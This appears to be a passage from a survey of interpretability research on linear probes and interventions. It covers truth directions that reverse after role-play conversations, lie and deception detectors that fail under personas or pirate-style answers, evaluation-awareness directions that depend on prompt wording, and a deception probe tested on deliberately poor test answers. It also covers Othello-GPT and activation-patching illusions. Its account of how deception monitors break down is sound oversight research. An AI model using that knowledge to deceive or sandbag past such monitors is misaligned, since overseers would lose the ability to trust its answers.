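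*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a language model would separate true statements from false ones when nobody labels its training text. It describes a one-layer transformer trained on text that grouped true statements together and false statements together. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false along a linear direction, which made the rest of the text easier to predict. If large models acquire their truth directions in a similar way, those directions help them identify the kind of text they are processing, and may depend on the surrounding text as well as on the statement.

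### A truth direction that reverses during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the surrounding text matters a great deal to whether a direction keeps its meaning. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google, and used yes/no questions. A language model wrote each question in two versions with opposite correct answers, so "yes" was right as often as "no" and a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the word. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

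The researchers appended both possible answers to every question and recorded the activation as Gemma processed the word "Yes" or "No". This shows how Gemma represents an answer even if it would never give it. They trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to predict whether the answer was correct. To summarise how well it separated the answers, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(question, correct answer) − φ(question, wrong answer)],

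where φ is the score that the regression gives before converting it to a probability. If the correct answer to a question scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the two scores to −1 and 2, it contributes −3. A negative total means that the probe mostly ranks wrong answers above correct ones.

First, the researchers told Gemma that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. Two examples of reversed answers followed. The probe separated the held-out answers cleanly before this exchange, but its margin was negative by the end. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, as did both kinds of probe on Alibaba's Qwen3 14B.

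The obvious explanation is that the probe tracked the answer Gemma was supposed to give, which is normally the correct one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, using factually correct labels in both cases. They also chose the layer by how well the probe did on the generic questions in all the contexts they planned to test, which gave the probe the best chance of working in those contexts.

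They then placed longer conversations before the questions. In one, taken from an earlier paper, a model talks about its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma hadn't written either conversation but received the text as if it had. The retrained probe still separated correct from wrong answers to the generic questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic, the margin between them became negative.

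| Share of questions that Gemma answered correctly | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What Gemma is ("Are you a large language model?") | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

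Gemma's answers changed along with the probe's scores. The chakras result is more convincing than the consciousness result, because the correct answer to a question about a model's consciousness is open to dispute. A consciousness conversation that Gemma took part in itself had a similar effect, so the result doesn't depend on using someone else's text. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version.

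### Did the probe fail, or did the model change?

The probe may never have measured truth. Retraining makes this less plausible but doesn't rule it out. On general facts, Gemma's answer was correct 99% of the time without a conversation and 12% of the time on opposite day. In an even mix of the two, it is correct about 55% of the time, so a probe that only tracked Gemma's likely answer would have done badly in training.

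The speaker's beliefs also still matched the labels in both contexts. Someone playing opposite day knows that sound can't travel through a vacuum and says it can as part of the game, but a guru who teaches the power of chakras sincerely believes in it. No training example had a speaker who sincerely believed something false, so "true" and "believed by the character that Gemma is playing" would have had the same labels throughout, which is the perfect aliasing that Jayabahu described.

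On the other reading, the probe was sound and Gemma's representation changed, so that after the conversation it treated different claims as factual. The stable generic facts support this up to a point, because they show that the direction still separated true from false in the same context. But three further experiments suggest that Gemma hadn't changed its mind in any lasting sense:

- In a scripted argument between two models about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth as Gemma processed each side's turns.
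- After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the user had openly requested as fiction, the scores barely moved. A story about a conscious language model moved them somewhat more, though still much less than the conversations did.
- When the user asked for a critical review of the chakras conversation and the model listed its own errors, the scores moved part of the way back.

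Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is playing, which makes the two readings less opposed than they look. Gemma's activations did change, but a direction labelled "true according to the current character" would have kept its meaning throughout. The label "factual" was wrong from the start, although tests on generic questions could not have revealed the error.

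Gemma might also still have represented the truth about chakras along some other direction. A probe trained on chakra questions from both before and after the conversation could test this, as Jayabahu's mixed training recovered the secret bit from a model that lied about it. The study doesn't include such a probe and covers few conversations. The researchers acknowledge that asking the question may itself shift the model into a different role.

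### Lie detectors and false personas

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Bürger, 2026) tested directly whether probes respond to the facts or to the character the model is playing. Three chat models were given short instructions to be one of 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from *1984*. Half of the 8,916 answers collected came from these characters and half from the ordinary assistant. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant says when it has no reason to lie.

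Eight probes from earlier work had to tell true answers from false ones. Most did fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer came after a character's instructions and every true answer came after the assistant's, so a probe could tell them apart from the instructions alone. When both kinds of answer came after the same character's instructions, several probes did much worse.

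To find out why, they built three datasets in which truth disagrees with a suspected confound:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt includes examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, so the model expects another wrong answer.
- **Persona belief.** The model plays a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and who may or may not say so.
- **Compliance.** The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

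The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own instructions | Both after the character's | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, affirmative and negated | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
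| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements as chat replies, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probes in the first two rows build on work by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger, and the last is the researchers' own. Its training data include questions that the model has been told to answer wrongly, with both answers labelled by whether they are true. This separates truth from obedience, much as the opposite-day prompt does. The researchers admit that the probe's perfect scores on the three confound tests are unsurprising, because they chose the training data to break those confounds. Its score of 0.976 on answers from characters is better evidence, because no characters appeared in its training data.

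The compliance column may exaggerate the problem with the older probes. A true answer also disobeys the instruction to be a flat-earther, so a probe that tracked only compliance should rank the answers in the second column backwards too. But the probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt has an AUROC of 0.032 in the compliance column and 0.901 in the second. It may be sensitive to obedience about formatting, or to the brackets themselves, without scoring every kind of obedience as truth.

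The new probe scored at least 0.900 on the character tests in all three models, including Gemma 3 27B, which Lampinen and colleagues also used. Even while Gemma plays a flat-earther, a linear direction can still separate what the ordinary assistant would call true from what it would call false. This suggests that role-play doesn't have to erase or reverse the information. But the tests set up each character with a brief instruction followed by one question, and nobody has tried this probe after a long conversation about chakras. The two studies also took their activations from different tokens.

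A probe can also pass every confound test and still fail. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored close to 1 on all three confound datasets but 0.171 on answers after the same character's instructions. Something other than likelihood, persona belief or formatting must have caused the low score, but von Klinski and colleagues don't know what.

### Answers in the style of a pirate

Sometimes a much smaller change makes a probe fail. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026; not the Kumar who studied concept removal) trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3 to distinguish answers given under an instruction to be honest from answers given under an instruction to lie. The AUROCs were at least 0.998. When Kumar asked for honest and dishonest answers in eight styles, such as pirate, Shakespearean and sarcastic, the average AUROC for the 27-billion-parameter model fell to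 0.485.

Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data, trained a new probe at layer 34 instead of 27, and tested it on the other four styles. The average score rose from 0.485 to 0.983, but most of that improvement came with the change of layer. On the same four test styles, a probe at layer 34 *without* the extra training data scored 0.921, so the added styles contributed only 0.062. Knowing that a better layer existed is still useful, but a researcher who had tested only on plain answers would have had no reason to prefer it.

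It is also unclear what the improved probe detects. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled as deceptive, Gemma had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. The original probe separated these from honest answers about as well as it separated real lies, with AUROCs of 0.998 and 1.000 for the largest model. It therefore seems to detect that Gemma has been told to deceive, whether or not Gemma lies. This also fits its poor transfer (AUROC 0.147) to a dataset in which the model's answer contradicts its estimated belief. Kumar tried other layers for such transfers, but on average this didn't help.

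### Directions that depend on the wording of the prompt

A direction can also fail to transfer between two descriptions of the same concept. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied evaluation awareness. Researchers often measure it by taking the average activation on prompts that announce a test and subtracting the average on prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, paired them in all 36 ways, and kept the task text identical.

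When Noël kept the wording the same and split the tasks into two halves, the two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different wordings had an average similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Checking a direction on new tasks with the same wording can therefore show that it is almost perfectly reproducible without testing whether another reasonable wording gives the same direction.

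Noël's directions produced different scores, although very different directions can produce similar ones, as may have happened with the two concept vectors for "rock". Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, 21 wordings made larger models appear more aware of being tested and 15 made them appear less aware, with correlations between size and score from −0.99 to 0.94. Four models are very few for a correlation, but a wording's trend was largely the same on separate halves of the test items, so it wasn't just noise in the items. Two published studies had found opposite trends, and Noël's 36 wordings produced results like both. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the scores.

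The examples researchers use to score these directions have their own confound. A classifier based only on which words a prompt contained could tell test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël also scrambled the labels in one study's published material, so that the resulting directions had nothing to do with tests. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Even a meaningless direction scores well above zero because the usual score takes the best layer and counts a reversed ranking as a success. These results don't show that models are unaware of being tested, and Noël doesn't claim that they do.

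### Grammaticality, a direction that does transfer

Some directions keep their meaning on new data much better. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) looked for a direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. The study used mass-mean probes and counted a probe as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes with shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points.

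They trained their first probe on a mixture of examples from linguistics papers and a textbook. They then tested it on 67 datasets from a separate benchmark, each about one kind of error, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject. It succeeded on 94% in the best model and 13% in the smallest. They also trained probes on one kind of error at a time and tested them on others. The success rate fell by only about 2 percentage points on average when they excluded tests in which both datasets concerned the same grammatical phenomenon. The probes detected no difference at the word just before an error, which is correct because the two versions of the sentence are still equally grammatical there.

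Ungrammatical sentences are usually less probable in all the datasets, so a probe's transfer between them can't rule out that it detects probability instead of grammaticality. Li and Kim reversed this correlation by fitting probes to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would then learn to classify improbable sentences as grammatical. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model.

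They also checked whether the probes responded to anything that makes a sentence sound odd. Grammar probes succeeded on only 11% of tests about properties such as plausibility, truth and vividness, compared with 56% of tests on other grammar datasets. They then took the difference of means from the datasets about these other properties and projected it out of the grammar direction. The new direction detected ungrammatical sentences about as well as before. As a control, they removed the average direction of other grammar datasets instead, and the probes stopped working. The grammar datasets therefore share a direction that the other datasets mostly lack.

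Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion from very different training data. They damaged ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words and trained a probe to tell the damaged versions from the originals. The probe transferred to real grammatical errors that people had judged, and detected them better than sentence probability did. It did worse than probability when both sentences were grammatical and only one was plausible, as a probe for grammar rather than plausibility should. The Gemma-2-9B probe, trained only on English, had an AUROC of 0.83 on Swedish and 0.67 on Chinese.

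The signal is broad but fairly weak. In the five models that Li and Kim tested on several languages, successful probes were right about 67% of the time in English and 61% in the other languages, where guessing would give 50%. Probes fitted to English worked well on other languages in the Llama models but often failed in Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B. A shared confound may also remain, because an ungrammatical sentence often contains one word that clashes with what came before, and the probability of the whole sentence measures that clash only roughly. Li and Kim leave open whether the direction has any causal role in the models.

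Even so, "grammatical" is a much better supported label than "true" was for Gemma's direction. One reason is the transfer across 67 datasets. The other is that the researchers listed the rival explanations that all the datasets shared and built data on which those explanations made different predictions.

### Is a stable correlation enough for a detector?

Someone who wants to monitor a model may not care what a direction means. A sailor can use a barometer to predict storms without knowing anything about air pressure, even though the barometer doesn't cause them. On this pragmatic view, a detector needs a stable correlation with the behaviour it should catch, whether or not the network uses the direction. Sharkey and colleagues similarly accepted correlations that hold on the data where the probe will run.

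Kumar suggests that a probe that recognises instructions to deceive could serve as an "intent monitor", even though it can't tell whether a lie was told. A company could use one to detect when customers instruct its model to deceive people. It would be of little help against a model that starts deceiving people without being told to, since all of Kumar's datasets rely on an instruction to deceive.

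A correlation that is stable in one setting may not hold in another. A barometer's reading falls when someone carries it up a mountain, even if the weather doesn't change. Someone who knows that it measures air pressure would expect this, but someone who has only a record of its successful forecasts at sea level would not. Lampinen's probe has a similar weakness. An operator might check it during a conversation by asking a few questions with known answers, such as the one about sound in a vacuum. After the chakras conversation, the probe would pass this check and still rank most answers about chakras the wrong way round.

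In the consciousness conversation, the probe's scores moved towards "not factual" for both correct and wrong answers. If both shift equally, neither the margin nor the AUROC changes. But if a monitor flags every answer that scores below 0, and correct answers drop from 2 to −1, it will start flagging correct answers.

When a detector fails on new data, the information may still be there. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play scenarios and tested it on three other datasets:

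| Test dataset | Trained on role-play | Trained on the test dataset's own examples |
|---|---|---|
| Report about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Confirming or denying insider trading | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Deliberately poor test answers | 0.606 | 0.869 |

For the second column, they trained a new probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. These scores may partly reflect confounds specific to each dataset, but a further experiment makes it less likely that confounds explain them entirely. The researchers searched the 100 directions for a small subset on which a probe trained on role-play transferred best. With about 14 directions, its AUROC rose to around 0.93 on the insider-trading report and 0.83 on the deliberately poor answers. So the role-play data could have yielded a much better detector,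 but the ordinary training procedure produced a direction that worked mainly for role-play.

Finding the right directions required labelled examples from the test datasets. To avoid using these labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the examples at each end of a direction and judge whether the contrast would apply to other data. This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading report, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on the deliberately poor answers. This counts slightly against the pragmatic view, because asking what each direction means improved a detector that wasn't supposed to need an explanation. Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether the model they were studying uses any of these directions.

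Even if a direction affects a model's answers, that doesn't guarantee it will keep its meaning on new data either. The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues analyzed influenced Gemma-2's answers, but a direction can affect a model's answers in one context and have no effect in another. Lampinen and colleagues shifted Gemma's activations, just before it answered, along a direction that normally makes it say "yes". After the chakras conversation, the same shift made it more likely to say "no".

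## What interventions add, and how they can mislead

An intervention is most convincing when researchers can predict exactly how it should change the output. Board games are useful for this because the rules determine which moves become legal when one piece changes colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model received only the sequence of squares played, without the colours, the board or the rules.

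After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues then trained a small neural network as a probe to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer it was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for an untrained copy of the model. But even a perfect probe can read a number that the network never uses, so they edited the board inside the network:

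1. Run the model on part of a game and read the board from its activations with the probe.
2. Choose one square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white.
3. Change the activation at the latest move in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the probe's cross-entropy for the new board.
4. Let the next layer run, then edit its activation too, because it also receives information about the old board from earlier moves. Continue to the last layer.
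5. If N moves are legal on the new board, compare them with the model's top N predictions.

Li and colleagues counted both illegal moves in the top N and legal moves missing from it, so each wrong move counted as two errors. The edited model made 0.12 errors per board, or about one wrong move in every 17 boards. Without the edit, its predictions had 2.68 errors per board when measured against the new board. The method worked just as well on 1,000 boards that can't occur in legal play, where the edit reduced errors from 2.59 to 0.06 per board.

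This supports the claim that Othello-GPT uses the information the probe reads to predict legal moves, at least on boards like these. Randomly damaging the activations would rarely make the model predict the moves that are legal on a specific different board. The impossible boards also make it unlikely that the edit just switched the model to a position it had memorised. The experiment doesn't locate the board in one layer, since editing five consecutive layers gave the best results.

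The intervention also doesn't establish how the model represents the board. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was nonlinear, because linear probes for black, white and empty squares did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabeled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player at each move. Their linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for the old labels.

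Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. If the model stores c·p along a direction, a linear probe can use that direction to tell perfectly whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, but it can't read the disc's colour, because a black disc scores 1 on half of the turns and −1 on the other half.

Nanda and colleagues then edited the model's representation of the board by adding a multiple of a "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction at every layer. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about the same as the 0.12 with the nonlinear probe. Two quite different descriptions of the representation therefore passed the same causal test.

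Nanda and colleagues also found that the model may not always need its board representation to predict legal moves. From about the middle of the game, they could often read all the legal moves from an earlier layer than the one where they could read the complete board. Editing the board representation in this part of the game still changed the predicted moves, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. They suggest that the model has several circuits for finding legal moves. Their results show that the board representation can influence predictions late in the game, but not that the model first computes the board and then derives every move from it.

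Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board layout without supervision with up to 99% accuracy, and finding similar board features across the models. They call this much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than earlier work provided. The results show that the finding isn't specific to one architecture, but accuracy and similarity are correlational evidence, so they can't replace the edits.

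### Changing the input instead

In natural language, it is harder to know what an edited activation should look like. One solution is to edit the sentence and let the network compute the activation. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) does this in Spanish, where changing the gender of a noun often means changing other words too. "El programador talentoso escribió el código" (the talented programmer wrote the code) becomes "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The algorithm uses the grammatical structure of the sentence to find the articles and adjectives that must change with the noun, so the "el" before "código" stays the same.

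For each sentence, they subtracted the feminine version's activation from the masculine version's. The average of these differences estimates the causal effect of gender on the activation. For comparison, they also used the original sentences, subtracting the average activation for feminine nouns from the average for masculine nouns. This second estimate can include confounds. For example, if masculine nouns occur more often in sports reports, the second estimate will partly measure the effect of sport.

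The estimate from edited sentences was more stable across two collections of text. When Amini and colleagues trained and tested ordinary probes on whole-sentence representations, accuracy for gender was above 90% on the original sentences but around 60% once the data included the edited ones. The probes had probably relied on words that tend to accompany one gender. But a native speaker judged only 76% of a sample of the gender edits to be correct, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from incorrect edits.

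An input edit produces activations that the network computes from text, although the text can be odd, such as a sentence in which a man gave birth to six babies. But the edit changes several words at once and can affect every layer, so it doesn't show which part of the network carries information about gender to the output. An activation edit can target one part, but it may change other properties or create activations that no sentence would produce.

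Amini and colleagues edited both sentences and activations. They calculated the average difference that editing gender in a sentence made to activations, then hid a word, added this difference to its activation or subtracted it, and compared the model's predictions with those for the edited sentence. Changing the activation closed 59% to 86% of the gap between the two sets of predictions, depending on the kind of word. The difference calculated from unedited sentences did nearly as well for gender and slightly better for grammatical number. In this case, controlling for confounds made the vector easier to interpret but not much better at changing the predictions.

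### Completeness and selectivity

An activation edit must change one property thoroughly and leave the others alone, as in Harding's test for use. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these requirements completeness and selectivity. (This isn't the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang measured with control tasks.) Canby and colleagues measured both by training validation probes that played no part in the edit.

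Suppose BERT has to fill the blank in "The boy with the key ___ the door", and a researcher edits the activation to make the subject plural. The validation probes give these probabilities:

| Property | Before the edit | After the edit | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject is plural | 5% | 80% | 100% |
| The noun before the blank ("key") is plural | 10% | 40% | 10% |

Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the result and the goal. For a property with two values, this distance is just the difference in probability, so completeness is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Selectivity is 1 minus the unwanted change, divided by the largest change that was possible. The probability for "key" rose by 0.3 and could have risen by 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.67. Canby and colleagues combine the two in their harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

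2 × 0.8 × 0.67 / (0.8 + 0.67) ≈ 0.73.

If BERT assigns a higher probability to "lock" than to "locks" after the edit, the researcher can't be sure whether it uses the number of the subject, as grammar requires, or the number of the nearest noun, which the edit also changed. An intervention that changed nothing would have a perfect selectivity of 1, but a completeness of only 0.05 and a reliability of about 0.1.

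Canby and colleagues tested several methods on BERT with sentences like this one. None was reliable at every layer, and the more complete edits tended to be less selective. Methods that remove a property, as in amnesic probing, were far less reliable than methods that replace its value. The more reliable methods had larger effects on BERT's predictions, so a small effect may mean that the edit was poor, not that BERT barely uses the property.

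*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies similar measures to Llama 3 8B and a small Pythia model. It reports perfect completeness for its own method and better reliability than older methods on most tests. Perfect completeness means that the edit fully changes the validation probe's output, but later layers may extract the property differently than the probe does. Selectivity likewise covers only the other properties that researchers chose to measure.

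### The subspace patching illusion

An edit can change the output exactly as predicted even though the network normally ignores the information in that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens when researchers patch only one direction. They take the activation h from one input, replace its score on a direction v of length 1 with the score from a second input, and leave everything at right angles to v unchanged:

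h_patched = h + (v·h_other − v·h)v.

Suppose part of a network has two numbers and passes twice the second number to the rest of the network. The first number is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but nothing uses it. The second is dormant, meaning that it is 0 for every input in the dataset but would affect the output if it changed. The activation is therefore (1, 0) for inputs with the concept and (−1, 0) for inputs without it.

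| Patch from the input with the concept | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First number only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 2 |

In the last row, the two inputs score −1/√2 and 1/√2 on the direction, a difference of √2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the activation. The scores differ because the concept changes the first number, but the patch also changes the second number, which affects the output. Copying the entire activation leaves the output unchanged, and no input in the dataset produces the patched activation, (0, 1). From the patch's effect alone, a researcher could easily conclude that the network stores the concept along (1, 1)/√2.

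Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In one prompt, Mary and John go shopping, John hands over some milk, and the text stops just before the recipient's name. The model correctly continues with "Mary", partly by using the order in which the names first appear. Researchers had already traced this information to attention heads, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8 seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless searched this MLP for a direction they could patch to make the model prefer "John". They also searched the residual stream after the same layer.

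The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the model's scores for the two names. At 100%, the scores are equal, and above 100% the wrong name scores higher. The disconnected part of an MLP direction is the part that the next matrix maps to zero. For the residual stream, it is the part that has no direct effect on which name three important attention heads attend to.

| What was patched | Average reduction of the gap | Answers changed |
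|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The residual stream direction doesn't have this problem. A held-out test wouldn't reveal the difference, because these results already come from sentences with new names, objects and places.

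Such directions are probably common. The MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden activations, which a matrix maps to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Some of these dimensions probably vary with any property that the residual stream carries. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They found similar directions in GPT-2 XL that changed its answer about the location of the Eiffel Tower. This could explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

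### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such directions are common but reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used. They argue that networks often spread information across many numbers, and that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore. They therefore consider a direction with a disconnected part to be an ordinary feature of distributed representations.

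Wu and colleagues' main argument uses a toy network from Makelov and colleagues. For an input x, the hidden layer is (x, 0, x), and the output is the third number plus twice the second, which is x. The third number seems to be the obvious place where the network carries x. But part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), is also disconnected, because raising the third number by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing this part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along this remainder, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. So the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also fails their test for illusions.

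This depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Patching normally uses a direction of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length brings the output back to 5. But the supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, then passes the test too, because removing its disconnected part and rescaling gives the same vector. The test therefore doesn't distinguish the two directions in this toy network as intended. The GPT-2 results are more informative because the two directions behave very differently there.

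Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The MLP patch changed only 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, and they take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a fall in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% could count as a reduction of about 50%. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but GPT-2 typically prefers the right name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of the gap would reduce this to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with such an effect could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the Eiffel Tower experiment was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only have learned to return one answer.

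The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, patching changed about 70% of answers when applied to the residual stream and 4% when applied to the MLP, and they too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. The two groups disagree about whether a direction represents something if it affects the output only when a patch separates it from the rest of the activation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definition of the true explanation. They think it possible but unlikely that the MLP contains two meaningful directions that normally cancel out, partly because such directions also appear with random weights.

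The patch shows that this direction can change GPT-2's answer, but it is poor evidence that GPT-2 normally uses the MLP to find the answer, since replacing the whole MLP activation has almost no effect. This distinction matters more than whether the result is called an "illusion". Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, which the layer's information has to pass through, and checking which parts of the network write to and read from them. The Othello edits were also made in the residual stream, so this problem is less likely to affect them.

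### Averages that hide opposite effects

Suppose a researcher thinks that Othello-GPT's "mine" direction means "black". On 100 of black's turns, she adds the direction to the activations for a square with a white disc, and the square changes to black. On 100 of white's turns, she adds it to the activations for a square with a black disc, and the square changes to white. If she measures only the change in the number of black discs, the average effect is (100 × 1 + 100 × (−1)) / 200 = 0. She would conclude that the direction has no effect on colour, even though it changed the colour every time.

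An average can also make it look as if most inputs respond in a way that only some do. Makelov and colleagues tested another residual stream direction, which they calculated from the attention heads that copy the name. Patching it reduced the gap between the two names by 111.5% on average, which suggests that the model now prefers the wrong name, but its answer changed in only 45.1% of cases. A few prompts with large reductions can pull the average above 100% while most answers stay the same.

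The average gender difference in the Spanish study has a similar limitation. For articles, adding this difference vector to the activation reduced the average gap in predictions from 4.85 to 0.67, but the remaining gap had a standard deviation of 1.14, so the vector fitted some sentences much worse than others. Researchers can avoid some of these mistakes by reporting how many inputs move in each direction and looking separately at groups that might respond differently, such as black's turns and white's turns.

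### Interventions also depend on a dataset

The result of an intervention can depend on which inputs researchers choose. Makelov and colleagues call a direction dormant if swapping its values between inputs in a given dataset barely changes the output, although some other value would change it. So a direction that is dormant for sentences about Mary and John might be active for computer code. Amini and colleagues found that even their input edits gave quite different estimates for natural sentences than for sentences built from templates, which all have similar structures.

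The result of an intervention also depends on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 9 and 11 in the dataset, and the output changes only if the activation falls below 5. Setting the activation to 0 changes every output, but swapping in its value from another input in the dataset changes none. The first result shows that the network depends on the activation staying high, and the second shows that the neuron doesn't explain why the network gives different outputs for these inputs.

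Researchers also choose how to measure success, and this choice is part of the argument over the MLP direction. Patching that direction appears to have a substantial effect if one measures the gap between the names (46.7%), but a negligible one if one counts changed answers (4.2%). A search for a direction can also overfit its training examples, which Makelov and colleagues found to be a real concern when their training data contained only a few names. Researchers should therefore report the inputs, replacement values and measure behind a causal claim, just as they should describe the dataset behind a probe's accuracy.

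### Several causal explanations for one network

Even when an intervention works perfectly on every input, more than one explanation may fit the result. In the toy network with the hidden layer (x, 0, x), patching the third number from an input x′ changes the output from x to x′. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect for every pair of inputs. The two directions are at right angles, yet each appears to be where the network stores x.

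Wu and colleagues explain this by writing the output as x − x + x. To see where the three terms come from, we can describe the first two hidden numbers by their scores on (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. Both scores are x/√2. The output is √2 times the first score, minus √2 times the second, plus the third hidden number:

√2 × x/√2 − √2 × x/√2 + x = x − x + x.

Patching the first number gives x′ − x + x = x′, and patching the third gives x − x + x′ = x′. The network can be described as copying x once and having a dormant number, or as copying x in two ways and subtracting it once. Both descriptions fit the same weights and outputs, so more patches of these two directions can't settle which is right.

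The two descriptions form what Joshi and colleagues (2026) call an equivalence class. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a standard under which a researcher should report both.

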